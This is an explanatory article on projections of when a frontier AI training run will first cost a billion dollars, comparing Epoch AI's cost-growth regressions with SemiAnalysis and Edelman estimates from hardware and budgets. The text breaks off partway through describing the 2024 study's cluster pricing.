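# Projections of frontier AI training costs to the first billion-dollar run

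## What a training run costs and how a cost trend is projected

The computation needed to train one of today's largest AI models costs tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. Developers rarely publish this cost, so outside analysts estimate it from reports about the hardware, how long it ran and the price of chips. In 2023 and 2024, several analysts also used their estimates to project future costs. The best-known projection comes from Cottier, Rahman and colleagues at Stanford University and Epoch AI, a research organization that collects data on AI. In *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (2024), they found that the cost of training a frontier model, defined as one of the ten models with the most training compute at its release, had multiplied by 2.4 every year since 2016. The most expensive model in their data was OpenAI's GPT-4, at about $40 million. They calculated that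 if costs kept growing at the same rate, the most expensive publicly announced model would cost about $1 billion to train by the start of 2027. In a shorter account for general readers, *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (2024), they concluded that only the best-funded organizations would then be able to train such models.

The projected date of the first billion-dollar training run depends on a starting cost and a growth rate, and both depend on what counts as the cost of a run.

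### Training runs, chip-hours and FLOP

Training sets a model's parameters, the billions of adjustable numbers inside it. The developer's computers pass large quantities of text, images or other data through the model and correct the numbers slightly after each batch. Developers run smaller experiments before the main computation, and some attempts fail. The final training run is the single computation that produces the released model, and most published training costs cover only this run.

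Analysts measure the size of a training run in chip-hours and in FLOP. A chip-hour is one processor working for one hour, so 10,000 chips running for 30 days use 7.2 million chip-hours. The processors are either GPUs, mostly from Nvidia, or TPUs, which Google designs for its own use. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and the total number of FLOP in a run is its training compute.

Sevilla, Heim and colleagues convert training time to compute by multiplying it by the number of chips, each chip's peak speed, and the utilization rate, which is the share of peak speed that the chips reach in practice. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or the network, and Epoch AI puts typical utilization in large runs at around 30 to 50 percent. Nvidia's 2020 A100 chip has a peak speed of 312 trillion operations a second. At 40 percent utilization, it performs about 4.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP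 in an hour. Epoch AI estimates GPT-4's training compute at 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would take roughly 47 million A100-hours at that rate.

### Four ways of pricing a run

A developer that buys its chips still owns them when the run ends, so amortized cost counts only the value the hardware loses during the run, plus the electricity. Cottier and colleagues assume that hardware loses value as fast as newer chips improve on it, or about 28 percent a year. A three-month run therefore uses up about 8 percent of the hardware's value at the start. Their $40 million figure for GPT-4, calculated from chip-hours, hardware prices and power consumption, is an amortized cost, and so is the projected $1 billion.

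Acquisition cost is the full purchase price of the same hardware. For GPT-4 it is an estimated $800 million, twenty times the amortized cost, which is lower because OpenAI could keep using the chips for other work afterward. Across the models in the study, acquisition cost is one to two orders of magnitude (OOMs, or factors of ten) higher than amortized cost, depending on how long the run lasted and how old the hardware was. Amortized cost is the better guide to whether a model can earn back what was spent on it. Acquisition cost matters more for who can enter the field, since someone has to buy the hardware first. A "billion-dollar training run" could refer to either cost, and by acquisition cost GPT-4 was already most of the way to a billion dollars in 2023.

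The simplest measure is cloud-price cost, the chip-hours of a run multiplied by the hourly price of renting such chips. The rent covers electricity, networking and the cloud company's profit. Cottier and colleagues found that cloud-price costs were about twice as high as amortized costs on average. They expect this measure to be too high for most frontier models, whose developers usually own their hardware or have private rental agreements.

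Rents also move with the market. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry, reported in *The Great GPU Shortage* that the price of a one-year rental of Nvidia's H100 rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 by March 2026. At those prices, ten million H100-hours would have cost $17 million in October and $23.5 million in March. SemiAnalysis also found customers renewing H100 contracts at the rates they had signed two or three years before. This is hard to reconcile with the assumption that hardware loses more than a quarter of its value each year. That assumption may suit the period the study covers, which ends in 2023, better than it suits a shortage.

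Development cost is the broadest measure of a single model's cost because it adds experiments, failed attempts and research staff to the final training run. Cottier and colleagues estimate that developing a model takes between 1.2 and 4 times as much compute as the final run alone, with a median of 2.2. They estimate GPT-4's amortized hardware cost over its whole development at about $90 million, excluding staff pay. Across the four models they examined this way, staff pay, including equity, made up 29 to 49 percent of total development cost. This measure still omits training data purchases and the data center that houses the computing cluster.

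### Fitting a line to the logarithm of cost

Training costs vary enormously. In Epoch AI's table, OpenAI's GPT-2 cost about $4,000 in February 2019 and GPT-4 about $40 million in March 2023. On an ordinary chart, every early model would sit near zero, so analysts plot the base-10 logarithm of the cost, which is 3.6 for GPT-2 and 7.6 for GPT-4. The logarithm also makes steady growth easy to recognize. If costs multiply by the same factor every year, their logarithm rises by the same amount every year, and the points fall along a straight line.

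A log-linear regression finds the straight line that best fits such points, usually by minimizing the sum of the squared vertical distances between the points and the line. The slope of the line is the growth rate. Cottier and colleagues fitted 41 models and found a slope of 0.38 OOM a year, which means costs grew by a factor of 10^0.38, or 2.4, each year. Using all the models matters a good deal, because someone who drew a line through GPT-2 and GPT-4 alone would conclude that costs grow almost tenfold a year.

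The study gives a 90 percent confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9 times a year for the growth rate. This interval and the shaded band around the trend line in the study's charts show uncertainty about the average cost of a frontier model at a given date. The costs of individual models vary much more widely. PaLM 2, which Google published two months after GPT-4 came out, cost an estimated $5 million, an eighth of the estimate for GPT-4. Publication date accounts for 58 percent of the variation in the logarithm of cost (the regression's R²), and the rest reflects differences between models of about the same age. More data would let analysts estimate the trend line more precisely, but it wouldn't reduce the scatter of models around it.

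The billion-dollar projection concerns the most expensive model, but the line describes the average one. Cottier and colleagues took the growth rate from the line and the starting cost from GPT-4. The eight models in Epoch AI's table from November 2022 to the end of 2023 have a median cost of about $9 million, less than a quarter of GPT-4's. At 2.4 times a year, costs would take about 1.7 years to grow from that median to GPT-4's cost. The projection therefore assumes that the ratio of the most expensive model's cost to those of its contemporaries will be about the same in 2027 as it was for GPT-4. That may well be a reasonable guess, but the regression provides no evidence for it.

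The estimates are also uncertain. For a model trained on GPUs, Cottier and colleagues think the true amortized cost is probably between 0.3 and 4 times their figure. An error that affects all models alike, such as a hardware price that is always too low by half, moves the whole trend line up or down without changing its slope. In Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023), Cottier was therefore more confident in the predicted growth of costs than in any predicted dollar amount. But predicting when a training run will first cost a billion dollars requires both a dollar amount and a growth rate.

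### The crossing date

The crossing date is the date on which a projected cost reaches one billion dollars. Suppose that a model costs C today and that costs multiply by g every year. After t years the cost is C × gᵗ. To find when it reaches a target T, set the two equal:

C × gᵗ = T

Dividing both sides by C and taking logarithms gives t × ln(g) = ln(T / C), and therefore

t = ln(target / starting cost) / ln(growth rate)

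The $1 billion target is 25 times GPT-4's starting cost of $40 million, so t is ln(25) / ln(2.4) = 3.22 / 0.875, or about 3.7 years. OpenAI published GPT-4 on March 15, 2023, which puts the crossing date in mid-November 2026. The projected cost by January 1, 2027 is about $1.1 billion, so "about $1 billion by the start of 2027" is a reasonable rounding. Using orders of magnitude gives the same result, since a factor of 25 is 1.40 OOM and 1.40 / 0.38 is about 3.7.

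The target and the starting cost enter the formula only as a ratio. Doubling the starting cost therefore brings the crossing date forward by exactly the time that costs take to double, a little over nine months at this growth rate, whether the starting cost is $4 million or $400 million.

Costs are in 2023 dollars, so inflation alone does not push a model past $1 billion. Dates refer to publication, which can come months after training ends. GPT-4, for example, finished training in August 2022, seven months before OpenAI published it. With a similar delay, a billion-dollar model published on the projected date might have finished training in the spring of 2026.

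The formula also assumes that g stays constant. Whether it does depends on what makes costs grow.

### Compute growth and price-performance

Training compute rises because developers use more chips, run them for longer and buy faster ones. Using more chips or running them for longer raises the cost in proportion. Whether faster chips raise it depends on their price, so analysts use price-performance, the computing speed that a dollar of hardware buys. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) gives it in FLOP per second per dollar, after adjusting prices for inflation. Epoch AI compares two Nvidia chips, the P100 of 2016 and the recent GB300. The newer chip costs about 5.5 times as much and delivers roughly 200 times the performance, so a dollar buys about 37 times as much computing.

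The hardware cost of a run is its compute in FLOP divided by the number of FLOP that a dollar buys. To get the second quantity, Epoch AI multiplied price-performance by the utilization rate and by the time that a chip stays in service, and held these at 35 percent and two years for every model. Now compare one year with the next. The constant factors cancel, and what remains is

growth in cost = growth in compute / growth in price-performance

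If compute grows fourfold in a year while a dollar buys 1.6 times as much computing, costs grow 2.5 times (4 ÷ 1.6). When growth is measured in orders of magnitude (OOM), the rates are subtracted instead of divided. The 2023 study estimated compute growth at 0.7 OOM a year and price-performance growth at 0.12, which implies cost growth of 0.58. A regression on the costs themselves gave 0.51, which is reasonably close given that the compute figure came from a somewhat different set of models.

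More recent numbers fit better. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that the training compute of frontier language models has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020, and AI chip performance per dollar by a factor of 1.49 a year since 2023. Dividing the first by the second gives cost growth of 3.4 times a year, close to Epoch AI's own figure of 3.5. On these numbers, higher spending accounts for about three-quarters of the growth in compute, measured in orders of magnitude, and better performance per dollar accounts for the rest. This agrees with Epoch AI's finding that most of the growth in compute since 2010 came from higher spending.

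The match is worse for the cost growth rate of 2.4 times a year. Epoch AI estimated that the compute of frontier models grew 4.2 times a year after 2018, and Cottier and colleagues used a price-performance growth of 0.14 OOM, or 1.38 times, a year. Dividing 4.2 by 1.38 gives cost growth of 3.0 times a year. Part of the gap probably arises because the 1.38 is for calculations with 32-bit numbers, while developers have moved to shorter number formats, which chips process faster. A dollar has therefore bought more training than the figure implies. Google's TPUs are another likely reason. They cost Google less than chips bought from other companies, and when Cottier and colleagues left out the models trained on TPUs, the growth rate in their regression rose to about 3 times a year.

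## Epoch AI's first cost trend, January 2023

The growth rate of 2.4 times a year replaced an earlier, less settled result. On January 31, 2023, six weeks before OpenAI published GPT-4, Epoch AI published Ben Cottier's estimates of the cost of the final training run for 124 AI systems released between June 2009 and July 2022. Costs across all 124 had grown by 0.49 orders of magnitude a year, or about 3.1 times. Among the 25 systems that used exceptionally large amounts of compute for their time, costs had grown by only 0.2 orders of magnitude a year, or about 1.6 times. These two rates would lead to very different costs after a decade, and Cottier relied partly on intuition to choose between them.

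### Pricing the compute

Developers often keep their chip-hours secret, so Cottier started from training compute, using the database that Sevilla, Heim and colleagues had built for *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022). To qualify for the database, a system had to advance the state of the art and be notable in some other way, such as having more than 1,000 citations. Recent systems had little time to collect citations, so the compilers chose those subjectively. The sample includes notable systems of every size, most far smaller than the frontier models in the 2024 study.

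Cottier then divided each system's compute by the number of FLOP a dollar buys. For example, OpenAI trained its language model GPT-3, published in 2020, on Nvidia V100 chips. Cottier put the price of a V100 at about $9,030, or 52 cents an hour over an assumed two years of continuous use before replacement. The chip's peak speed is 112 trillion operations a second. At an assumed 35 percent utilization, it performs 1.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in an hour, so a dollar buys about 2.7 × 10¹⁷. GPT-3 took roughly 3 × 10²³ FLOP, which puts its estimated training cost at $1.1 million.

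Both assumptions are rough, since Cottier thought the replacement time could be anywhere from one to four years and the utilization rate from 10 to 60 percent. Chip prices and compute are also uncertain, and with all four combined, the true cost of a system could be between one-fifth of the estimate and five times the estimate. The formula also leaves out electricity, which would have added about $167,000 for GPT-3, so these figures cover slightly less than amortized cost in the 2024 study.

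Cottier priced the hardware in two ways. The first used the price-performance trend on the day each system came out, taken from Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance*. That study covered 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021 and found that price-performance doubled every 2.46 years. This method works for any system, regardless of its training hardware, but it is unrealistic because developers buy their chips months or years before they publish. They also tend to buy data center GPUs, for which Nvidia seems to charge a large premium. On average, the data center GPUs in Cottier's sample delivered about 2.5 times less computing per dollar than the trend line.

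The other way, used for GPT-3 above, takes the reported price and peak speed of the GPU the developers actually trained on. Cottier could do this for only 48 systems, all trained on Nvidia chips. At least 25 others, including some of the most expensive in the dataset, were trained on Google's TPUs.

| | GPU trend line | Actual GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Systems | 124 | 48 |
| Cost growth, OOM a year (90% interval) | 0.51 (0.45 to 0.57) | 0.44 (0.34 to 0.52) |
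| GPT-3 | $0.7 million | $1.1 million |
| Megatron-Turing NLG (2021) | $2.1 million | $3.0 million |
| Average notable system by 2030 (90% interval) | $500 million ($90 million to $3 billion) | $200 million ($8 million to $2 billion) |

Costs based on actual GPU prices are about twice as high on average as those based on the trend line. The growth rates differ only because the samples do; for the same 48 systems, both methods gave 0.44 OOM a year. Cottier trusted the actual prices more for the cost of any one system and the trend line more for growth, because its larger sample gave steadier results. Depending on the range of dates, the growth rate varied from 0.44 to 0.58 for the larger sample and from 0.35 to 0.84 for the smaller one. The headline rate of 0.49 is a weighted mixture of the two growth estimates, with a 90 percent interval of 0.37 to 0.56.

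### Two trends that could not both continue

The 25 large-scale systems belong to a group that Sevilla and colleagues noticed in the compute data. From late 2015, beginning with AlphaGo, the program that Google's DeepMind built to play the board game Go, a few systems used 10 to 100 times as much compute as the rest. The researchers first picked these out by eye, then found a threshold that reproduced their choice. The logarithm of a system's compute had to be at least 0.76 standard deviations above the mean for systems published within two years of it. The group's compute had grown by 0.4 OOM a year, against 0.7 for all systems since 2010, though the researchers cautioned that with so few data points the slower rate might be noise.

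Cottier reused the group of systems, added five newer ones by eye, and estimated their training costs from the GPU trend line. The estimated costs grew by 0.2 orders of magnitude a year, with a 90 percent interval of 0.1 to 0.4. Cottier considered this strong enough evidence that the cost of the most expensive runs was growing significantly more slowly than that of notable systems in general.

Much of the difference comes from a few early outliers. AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo published in October 2017, cost an estimated $1.5 million, which is 3.7 OOM, or about 5,000 times, above the trend for all systems. The next system in the data to cost more was Megatron-Turing NLG, a language model from Microsoft and Nvidia, four years later. Google's PaLM, published in 2022, cost twice as much as AlphaGo Zero but was only 1.7 OOM above the trend. Such high points early in the data make the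 regression line less steep. Costs rose by just 18 percent a year from AlphaGo Zero to Google's Minerva, the most expensive system in the data at $3.27 million, but doubled every year from GPT-3 to Minerva.

The selection rule also flattened the trend. It selects systems by their distance from their contemporaries, so a few very large systems make it harder for others from those years to qualify. When Cottier and colleagues tried a rule of this kind in 2024, they found that it set an artificially flat lower bound on costs, excluded many earlier models and produced a flatter trend than their other methods. By then, Epoch AI had replaced the old definition with the top-ten rule that the 2024 study also uses. On the same compute data through May 2024, the old definition gives growth of 3.7 times a year and the new one gives 5.3 times.

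Cottier knew about the outliers in 2023 and thought they made future costs more uncertain but did not undercut the finding of slower growth. He was partly right. Epoch AI later found that growth in frontier compute had slowed after about 2018, even with the two largest AlphaGo systems excluded. But 0.2 OOM a year was probably too low. The two intervals, 0.1 to 0.4 and 0.37 to 0.56, overlap only between 0.37 and 0.40, and the 0.38 OOM a year that Cottier and colleagues measured in 2024 falls in that overlap.

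Cottier pointed out that the two trends could not both continue for long, because the average system would come to cost more than the large-scale ones, which were chosen for their exceptional size. At the published rates, this would happen around the end of 2026. In the forecasts for the beginning of 2030, the average notable system would cost $500 million, about six times as much as a large-scale system at $80 million (with an interval of $6 million to $700 million).

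Cottier soon worried that readers would take these extrapolations for reliable predictions. By February 9, nine days after publication, they had been removed from the charts for that reason, according to a note in the forum summary of *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning*. A reader commented that, if the study was right, big models would cost more than $100 million each by 2030. Cottier replied that even the biggest developers might plausibly not want to spend $100 million on the computation for a final training run by then.

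### Two routes to $233 billion

Cottier's own forecasts estimated when the most expensive run would cost $233 billion, or 1 percent of the gross domestic product (GDP) of the United States in 2021. This threshold follows Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast of when AI might transform the economy, which capped spending on a single run at 1 percent of the richest country's GDP.

The naive projection extends the historical trend from Minerva, which came out at the end of June 2022 and cost $3.27 million to train. Reaching $233 billion from there requires growth of 4.85 orders of magnitude. At 0.49 orders of magnitude a year, this would take 9.9 years, so costs would reach that level in 2032, with an interval of 2031 to 2036. At the rate for large-scale systems, 0.2 orders of magnitude a year, they would reach it in 2047.

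The adjusted route was Cottier's best guess. It starts at the beginning of 2025 at $380 million (90 percent interval $55 million to $1.5 billion), grows by 0.2 OOM a year (0.1 to 0.3) and reaches the endpoint in 2040 (2033 to 2062). The higher starting cost partly offsets the slower growth, and by the same arithmetic both routes pass $1 billion during 2027. The eight-year gap between their end dates comes from the difference in growth after that.

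To get the starting cost, Cottier first extended Minerva's cost to 2025 at the historical rate, which gives about $60 million. Cottier then doubled this figure because Minerva's cost came from the GPU trend line, which gives costs about half as high as actual GPU prices do. Cottier also considered that large buyers probably negotiate discounts and that GPUs get cheaper after their release, which together suggested that true costs were only 46 percent of the estimates. However, accounting for renting from cloud companies, electricity, and equipment such as switches and cables doubled the costs. To Cottier's surprise, these last two corrections roughly canceled out.

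Several of these numbers were guesses. Cottier had no data on bulk discounts and assumed that large buyers pay half the reported price. The 20 percent allowance for switches, cables and similar hardware was based on intuition. It was much too small, because servers and networking together cost about as much as the chips in the 2024 study.

Cottier doubled the estimate one last time in deference to other people's estimates. The researcher Lennart Heim had put PaLM's cloud-price cost as high as $23.1 million. Google Cloud's 55 percent discount on three-year rentals would reduce that to $10.4 million, still more than three times Cottier's $3.2 million. Doubling $60 million twice gives $240 million. The published figure of $380 million is higher, probably because it is the mean of a range in which a few very high values pull up the average.

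Raising the starting cost was right, because Minerva was a poor baseline. Cottier thought it more than 70 percent likely that Minerva was the most expensive run of 2022, even counting runs not yet public. But OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 that August, at a cost that Cottier and colleagues later estimated at $40 million. A change in method doesn't fully explain the difference, because GPT-4's compute comes to about $38 million under the 2023 assumptions with a price of $12,500 for an A100.

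### Reasons to expect slower growth

Cottier first estimated the growth rate from a mixture of the all-systems and large-scale trends, which gave 0.39 orders of magnitude a year with an interval of 0.13 to 0.55. He then lowered the estimate for three reasons.

The first reason to expect slower growth was the limit on what a company would spend. At 0.39 orders of magnitude (OOM) a year, the most expensive run would cost about $200 billion in 2035. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had revenue of $258 billion in 2021, and Cottier found it implausible that the company would spend most of a year's revenue on one model. He thought that as AI earned more, a run of that size by 2035 was more than 10 percent likely, but not more than 50 percent. His best guess for growth therefore had to be below 0.4 OOM a year.

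Cotra had also argued that raising money would become noticeably harder for training runs above about $1 billion, even for very well-resourced developers. In that forecast, spending doubles only every two years after 2025, or 0.15 orders of magnitude a year.

The remaining argument came from *AI and Compute* (Lohn and Musser, 2022), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. It extrapolated the cost of compute and concluded that the growth could not last long, because a single run would cost as much as US GDP by about 2027. However, its trend starts at about $450 million in 2021 and rises by 1.0 OOM a year. Cottier was 70 percent confident that the most expensive run of 2021 had cost less than a tenth of that starting figure. Because the projection starts so high and grows so fast, it is weak evidence against growth of 0.39 OOM a year from a few million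 dollars.

Cottier first cut the rate by a quarter, from 0.39 to 0.3, as a personal view before deferring to anyone else. Combined with a starting cost of $200 million, this gave a projected cost of $233 billion in 2036. Cottier then deferred more strongly to Cotra and cut the original rate by half instead, to 0.2, describing the size of this adjustment as entirely intuitive. The 2024 study later measured a historical rate for frontier models that almost exactly matched the unadjusted 0.39.

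Most of these reasons concern the distant future, when a single run starts to strain the budget of a giant company or a country. They matter much less for cost growth from tens of millions of dollars to a billion. Cottier meant the 0.2 OOM a year as an average over the whole period until AI transforms the economy. He thought the costs of large-scale systems would most likely grow faster than 0.3 OOM a year over some stretch of two to five years before then, because investment would pick up once AI had a demonstrable effect on the economy.

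## SemiAnalysis and other calculations from hardware and budgets, 2023

A week before Epoch AI published Cottier's forecasts, SemiAnalysis founder Dylan Patel estimated the cost of training future models in *The AI Brick Wall* (2023). He asked how large a model a company could afford to train on the chips then available, rather than extrapolating from past costs. He estimated about $300 million for a dense model with 1 trillion parameters and about $30 billion for one with 10 trillion. A dense model, such as GPT-3 or PaLM, uses all its parameters on every piece of text it processes. Because Patel tied his estimates to model size rather than to dates, they can be used to date the first billion-dollar run only if the reader already knows when developers will build models that large.

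### From parameters to dollars

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. DeepMind's work on a 2022 model called Chinchilla suggested that developers get the most from a fixed amount of compute if they train on about 20 tokens per parameter. A model with 1 trillion parameters therefore needs 20 trillion tokens. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, two to run the token through the model and four to work out the corrections. That gives

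6 × (1 × 10¹²) × (2 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP

or nearly six times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4.

Patel put the highest achievable utilization of A100s at about 60 percent. At that rate an A100 performs 6.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in an hour, and the run takes 178 million A100-hours. SemiAnalysis had surveyed startups and larger companies and arrived at a price of about $1.50 per A100-hour in large clusters, which brings the total to $267 million. Patel's rounder figure of $300 million corresponds to 200 million A100-hours, or a utilization of 53 percent. A cluster of 100,000 A100s would supply those 200 million hours in 83 days, which matches his estimate of about three months.

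The same steps reproduce Patel's figure of $1.75 million for a model with 70 billion parameters if utilization is 45 percent, which fits his remark that utilization rises from 40 to 60 percent as models get larger. MosaicML, a company that trained models for customers, was charging about $2.5 million for a model of that size, roughly 40 percent more, though its price included software tools. Patel described his figures as a theoretical optimum. They are based on cloud prices and leave out the costs of staff, data preparation and recovery from failures.

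A model with ten times the parameters costs a hundred times as much to train because it also needs ten times the data. With N parameters and 20 × N tokens, training compute is 6 × N × 20N, or 120 × N². Patel gave no model size for a $1 billion run, but it can be calculated from his figure of $300 million for 1 trillion parameters. A $1 billion run costs 3.3 times as much, and the square root of 3.3 is about 1.8, so the model would have about 1.8 trillion parameters.

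| Dense parameters | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | A100-hours | Cost at $1.50 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²³ | 1.2 million | $1.75 million |
| 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | 200 million | $300 million |
| 1.8 trillion | 37 trillion | 4.0 × 10²⁶ | 670 million | $1 billion |
| 10 trillion | 200 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁸ | 20 billion | $30 billion |

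Patel put the brick wall somewhere between 1 trillion and 10 trillion parameters. A cluster for the 1-trillion-parameter model would cost a few billion dollars, which the largest technology companies could fit into their data center budgets. Training the 10-trillion-parameter model would take over two years on a million A100s, and finishing it in three months would require hundreds of billions of dollars of servers. A billion-dollar run falls near the affordable end of this range and would take about nine months on 100,000 A100s, so by Patel's account cost alone did not rule it out even in 2023.

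### Faster chips and sparse models

The calculation holds the hardware fixed. Patel applied his limits to "current hardware" and added that better chips were on the way. Nvidia's next data center chip, the H100, is about three times as fast as the A100 at the same number format, and faster still with 8-bit numbers. Patel and Nishball (2024), in *100,000 H100 Clusters*, reported that developers were reaching 40 percent utilization with 16-bit numbers and 35 percent with 8-bit ones. Epoch AI gives $2 as the general price of an H100-hour. On these figures, the 1-trillion-parameter model would cost about $170 million with 16-bit numbers, or just under $100 million with 8-bit ones, instead of $300 million. A billion dollars would then pay for a dense model of 2.4 trillion parameters in the 16-bit format or 3.2 trillion in the 8-bit format.

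The assumption that models are dense mattered far more. Patel and Wong's *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE* (2023) described GPT-4 as sparse, meaning that it uses only some of its parameters on each token. OpenAI has kept the design secret, and SemiAnalysis assembled its account from many sources. The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* (2023) lists the main figures as about 1.8 trillion parameters, 13 trillion tokens of training data and a training cost of around $63 million. Most of the parameters are in 16 blocks called experts, each with about 111 billion, and each token passes through two of them.

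By Patel's January formula, a dense model of that size would have cost about $1 billion. The difference comes almost entirely from compute. Patel and Nishball put GPT-4's training compute at 2.15 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Dividing that by 6 and by 13 trillion training tokens gives about 276 billion parameters used per token, which is two experts plus some parts that every token passes through. GPT-4 therefore used 6.5 times fewer parameters per token than a dense model of its size, and it trained on 2.8 times fewer tokens than the Chinchilla rule would prescribe for such a model. Together, these two factors reduce compute about 18-fold.

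Patel expected this. The second half of his article's title was *How GPT 4 Will Break Past It*, and he thought OpenAI would use some of the techniques he went on to describe. The wall applied to models that use all their parameters for every token. Five months before he wrote, OpenAI had finished training a model that uses only some of its parameters for each token. His method still works for such models, using the number of parameters active per token instead of the total.

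### SemiAnalysis's later figures

By July 2023 Patel and Wong considered training costs "irrelevant" to the largest companies, for which even hundreds of millions of dollars were a trivial expense. They predicted that several companies would train models on supercomputers worth over $100 billion "over the next few years". That figure is the cost of acquiring the hardware. Under Cottier and colleagues' depreciation assumptions, a three-month run on a new $100 billion supercomputer would have an amortized cost of about $8 billion before electricity. The phrase "the next few years" is too vague to calculate a growth rate from.

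In August 2023, Patel and Nishball of SemiAnalysis wrote in *Google Gemini Eats The World* that they expected Google to exceed the compute of GPT-4's pre-training, the main stage of its training, by 5 times before the end of the year. They saw a clear path to 20 times by the end of 2024. By SemiAnalysis's own later account, the expected 5-times increase did not appear in released models. In June 2024 they wrote that every model released so far was roughly at GPT-4's level of training compute, and they described the compute of Google's Gemini Ultra as similar to GPT-4's or higher.

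The 2024 articles about clusters come closest to a dated projection of cost. Patel and Nishball put the servers for a cluster of 100,000 H100s at more than $4 billion. In *Multi-Datacenter Training* (2024), Patel, Nishball and Eliahou Ontiveros reported that the leading clusters had reached 100,000 GPUs that year and that developers were working on clusters of more than 300,000 for 2025. Running 100,000 H100s for 100 days takes 240 million chip-hours, which cost $480 million at $2 an hour. Running three times as many would cost $1.4 billion, so a single run on a 2025 cluster could have passed $1 billion at cloud prices. Neither article predicted such a run, and a cluster's size sets only an upper limit on the size of a run, since its owner can split the chips among many jobs.

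Patel went further on the Dwarkesh Podcast in October 2024, saying that the effective capacity of the largest clusters was growing about tenfold a year and that 10³⁰ FLOP was "very possible in 2028 or 2029" on hardware worth several hundred billion dollars. Reaching 10³⁰ by then from GPT-4's compute would mean growth of 5 to 9 times a year. However, his total includes much more than what analysts usually count as a final training run, such as the computation that generates synthetic training data. For this reason, he considered the usual formula of six times parameters times tokens a poor guide to future models.

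SemiAnalysis projected the cost of models by size, the value of hardware and the growth of compute, but not a growth rate for the cost of a training run. Epoch AI published the trend of 2.4 times a year.

### Edelman's estimate from company spending

Yafah Edelman's *Report on Frontier Model Training* (2023) worked from company accounts rather than a model's parameters. Edelman estimated that GPT-4 had cost about half a billion dollars and that the next frontier models would cost on the order of a billion. Renting the hardware for GPT-4's final training run alone would have cost about $60 million, by Edelman's estimate. That figure was based on SemiAnalysis's estimate of $63 million, which Edelman trusted more than Epoch AI's $40 million.

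Edelman defined cost as the money a company has to spend to create a model. This is the full purchase price of the hardware, plus salaries, electricity and other running costs while the company designs and trains the model, which takes up to about a year. The definition combines acquisition cost with part of development cost, and it is useful for estimating how much capital a newcomer would need.

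The main evidence was a leaked projection of OpenAI's expenses for 2022, the year it trained GPT-4. The company expected to spend $416 million on computing and data and $89 million on staff, a total of $505 million. Edelman checked this against the price of the hardware. 25,000 A100s at $15,000 each cost $375 million. Edelman estimated that GPUs make up about 70 percent of the hardware cost of such a cluster, with most of the rest going to networking, so the whole cluster would cost about $540 million.

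The agreement between these two numbers is weaker support for either than it seems, because they measure different things. OpenAI rents its computing from Microsoft, so the $416 million was probably a year's bill for everything the company ran, including work unrelated to GPT-4. The $540 million is the cost of buying one cluster outright. Edelman acknowledged that the leaked figures were not specifically about GPT-4 and used them as a baseline.

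Most of the gap between $60 million and half a billion dollars is the cost of hardware that remains usable after the run. A 95-day run uses less than a tenth of the hours that a chip can work in three years. Edelman argued for counting the rest because the low hourly prices behind the rental estimate require commitments of several years. In January, Patel had cited Microsoft's price of $1.36 an hour for an A100 with a three-year commitment. Edelman compared such contracts to mortgages, because they run for about as long as the hardware is useful and the customer keeps paying after the model is finished.

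Staff account for another $89 million of the gap, and experiments before the final run account for some of the rest. By Cottier and colleagues' estimates, those experiments add only about $50 million if cost means the value used up.

One reader objected that Edelman was charging too much to a single model. If OpenAI bought $375 million of A100s and used them for six months of tests, three of training and nine of answering users' requests, then half of the purchase price, about $188 million, would count toward GPT-4's cost. Edelman replied that this accounting choice was the one they were least confident in, but gave two reasons for keeping it. Depreciation is hard to calculate when the market changes so fast, and the resale value of a chip depends on whether AI turns out to be profitable. Edelman thought it possible that A100s were by then worth more than OpenAI had paid for them. The reader's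 division seems fairer for estimating how much a model costs its developer.

The reader also found it implausible that about 86 percent of the compute could go to tests before the final run. Later evidence makes that share more plausible, at least for a company as a whole. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028* (2026), Patel said that a leading lab had so far devoted about 50 percent of its compute to research, 10 percent to developing the models it releases and 40 percent to serving users. Excluding the compute used to serve users, research takes five-sixths, or 83 percent. OpenAI had few users to serve in 2022, since it released ChatGPT only at the end of November. If it split its compute between research and development in the same proportions, development would have taken one-sixth of the $416 million, or about $69 million. That is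 close to the rental estimate for GPT-4's final run, though the match may be partly luck, because Patel was describing much larger companies four years later.

Edelman based the estimate of $1 billion for the next models on what companies were raising and reportedly planning to spend. Anthropic had reportedly told investors that its next model would cost that much, and Inflection AI, another developer, had raised about $1.5 billion and had probably put much of it into a supercomputer. Edelman did not fit a growth rate or name a year. If the final run's share of the total stayed the same as for GPT-4, renting the hardware for it would cost about $120 million, so the estimate also describes a much smaller computation than a billion-dollar training run.

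## The 2024 Epoch AI and Stanford study: 2.4 times a year and a billion dollars by 2027

In June 2024, Cottier returned to the subject with co-authors from Epoch AI and Stanford. This time they looked only at models that were the largest of their day and priced whole clusters, including the servers and the network.

### The models and the prices

Epoch AI's database of notable models had 796 entries at the time. Cottier and colleagues kept the 276 that had a compute estimate and were released between October 1, 2015, which Sevilla and colleagues give as the start of the large-scale era, and the end of 2023. They left out fine-tuned versions, made by training an existing model further, if the database listed the original separately. They then selected 41 frontier models, each of which ranked among the ten with the most training compute on the day of its release.

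Whether a model ranks in the top ten by compute depends only on the other very large models in the database. Under a rule based on distance from the average, like the one Cottier used in 2023, selection also depends on how many smaller models the database happens to include. But some developers bought their compute cheaply, so the ten largest models at a given time were not always the ten most expensive.

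The team also collected 142 hardware prices from 2015 to 2023, covering 24 types of chip. Of these, 52 were purchase prices and 90 were cloud rental prices.

### From one chip to a cluster

A chip needs a server around it, with ordinary processors, memory and fast links to the neighboring chips, and the servers need a network between them. Cottier and colleagues therefore scaled up the price of each chip:

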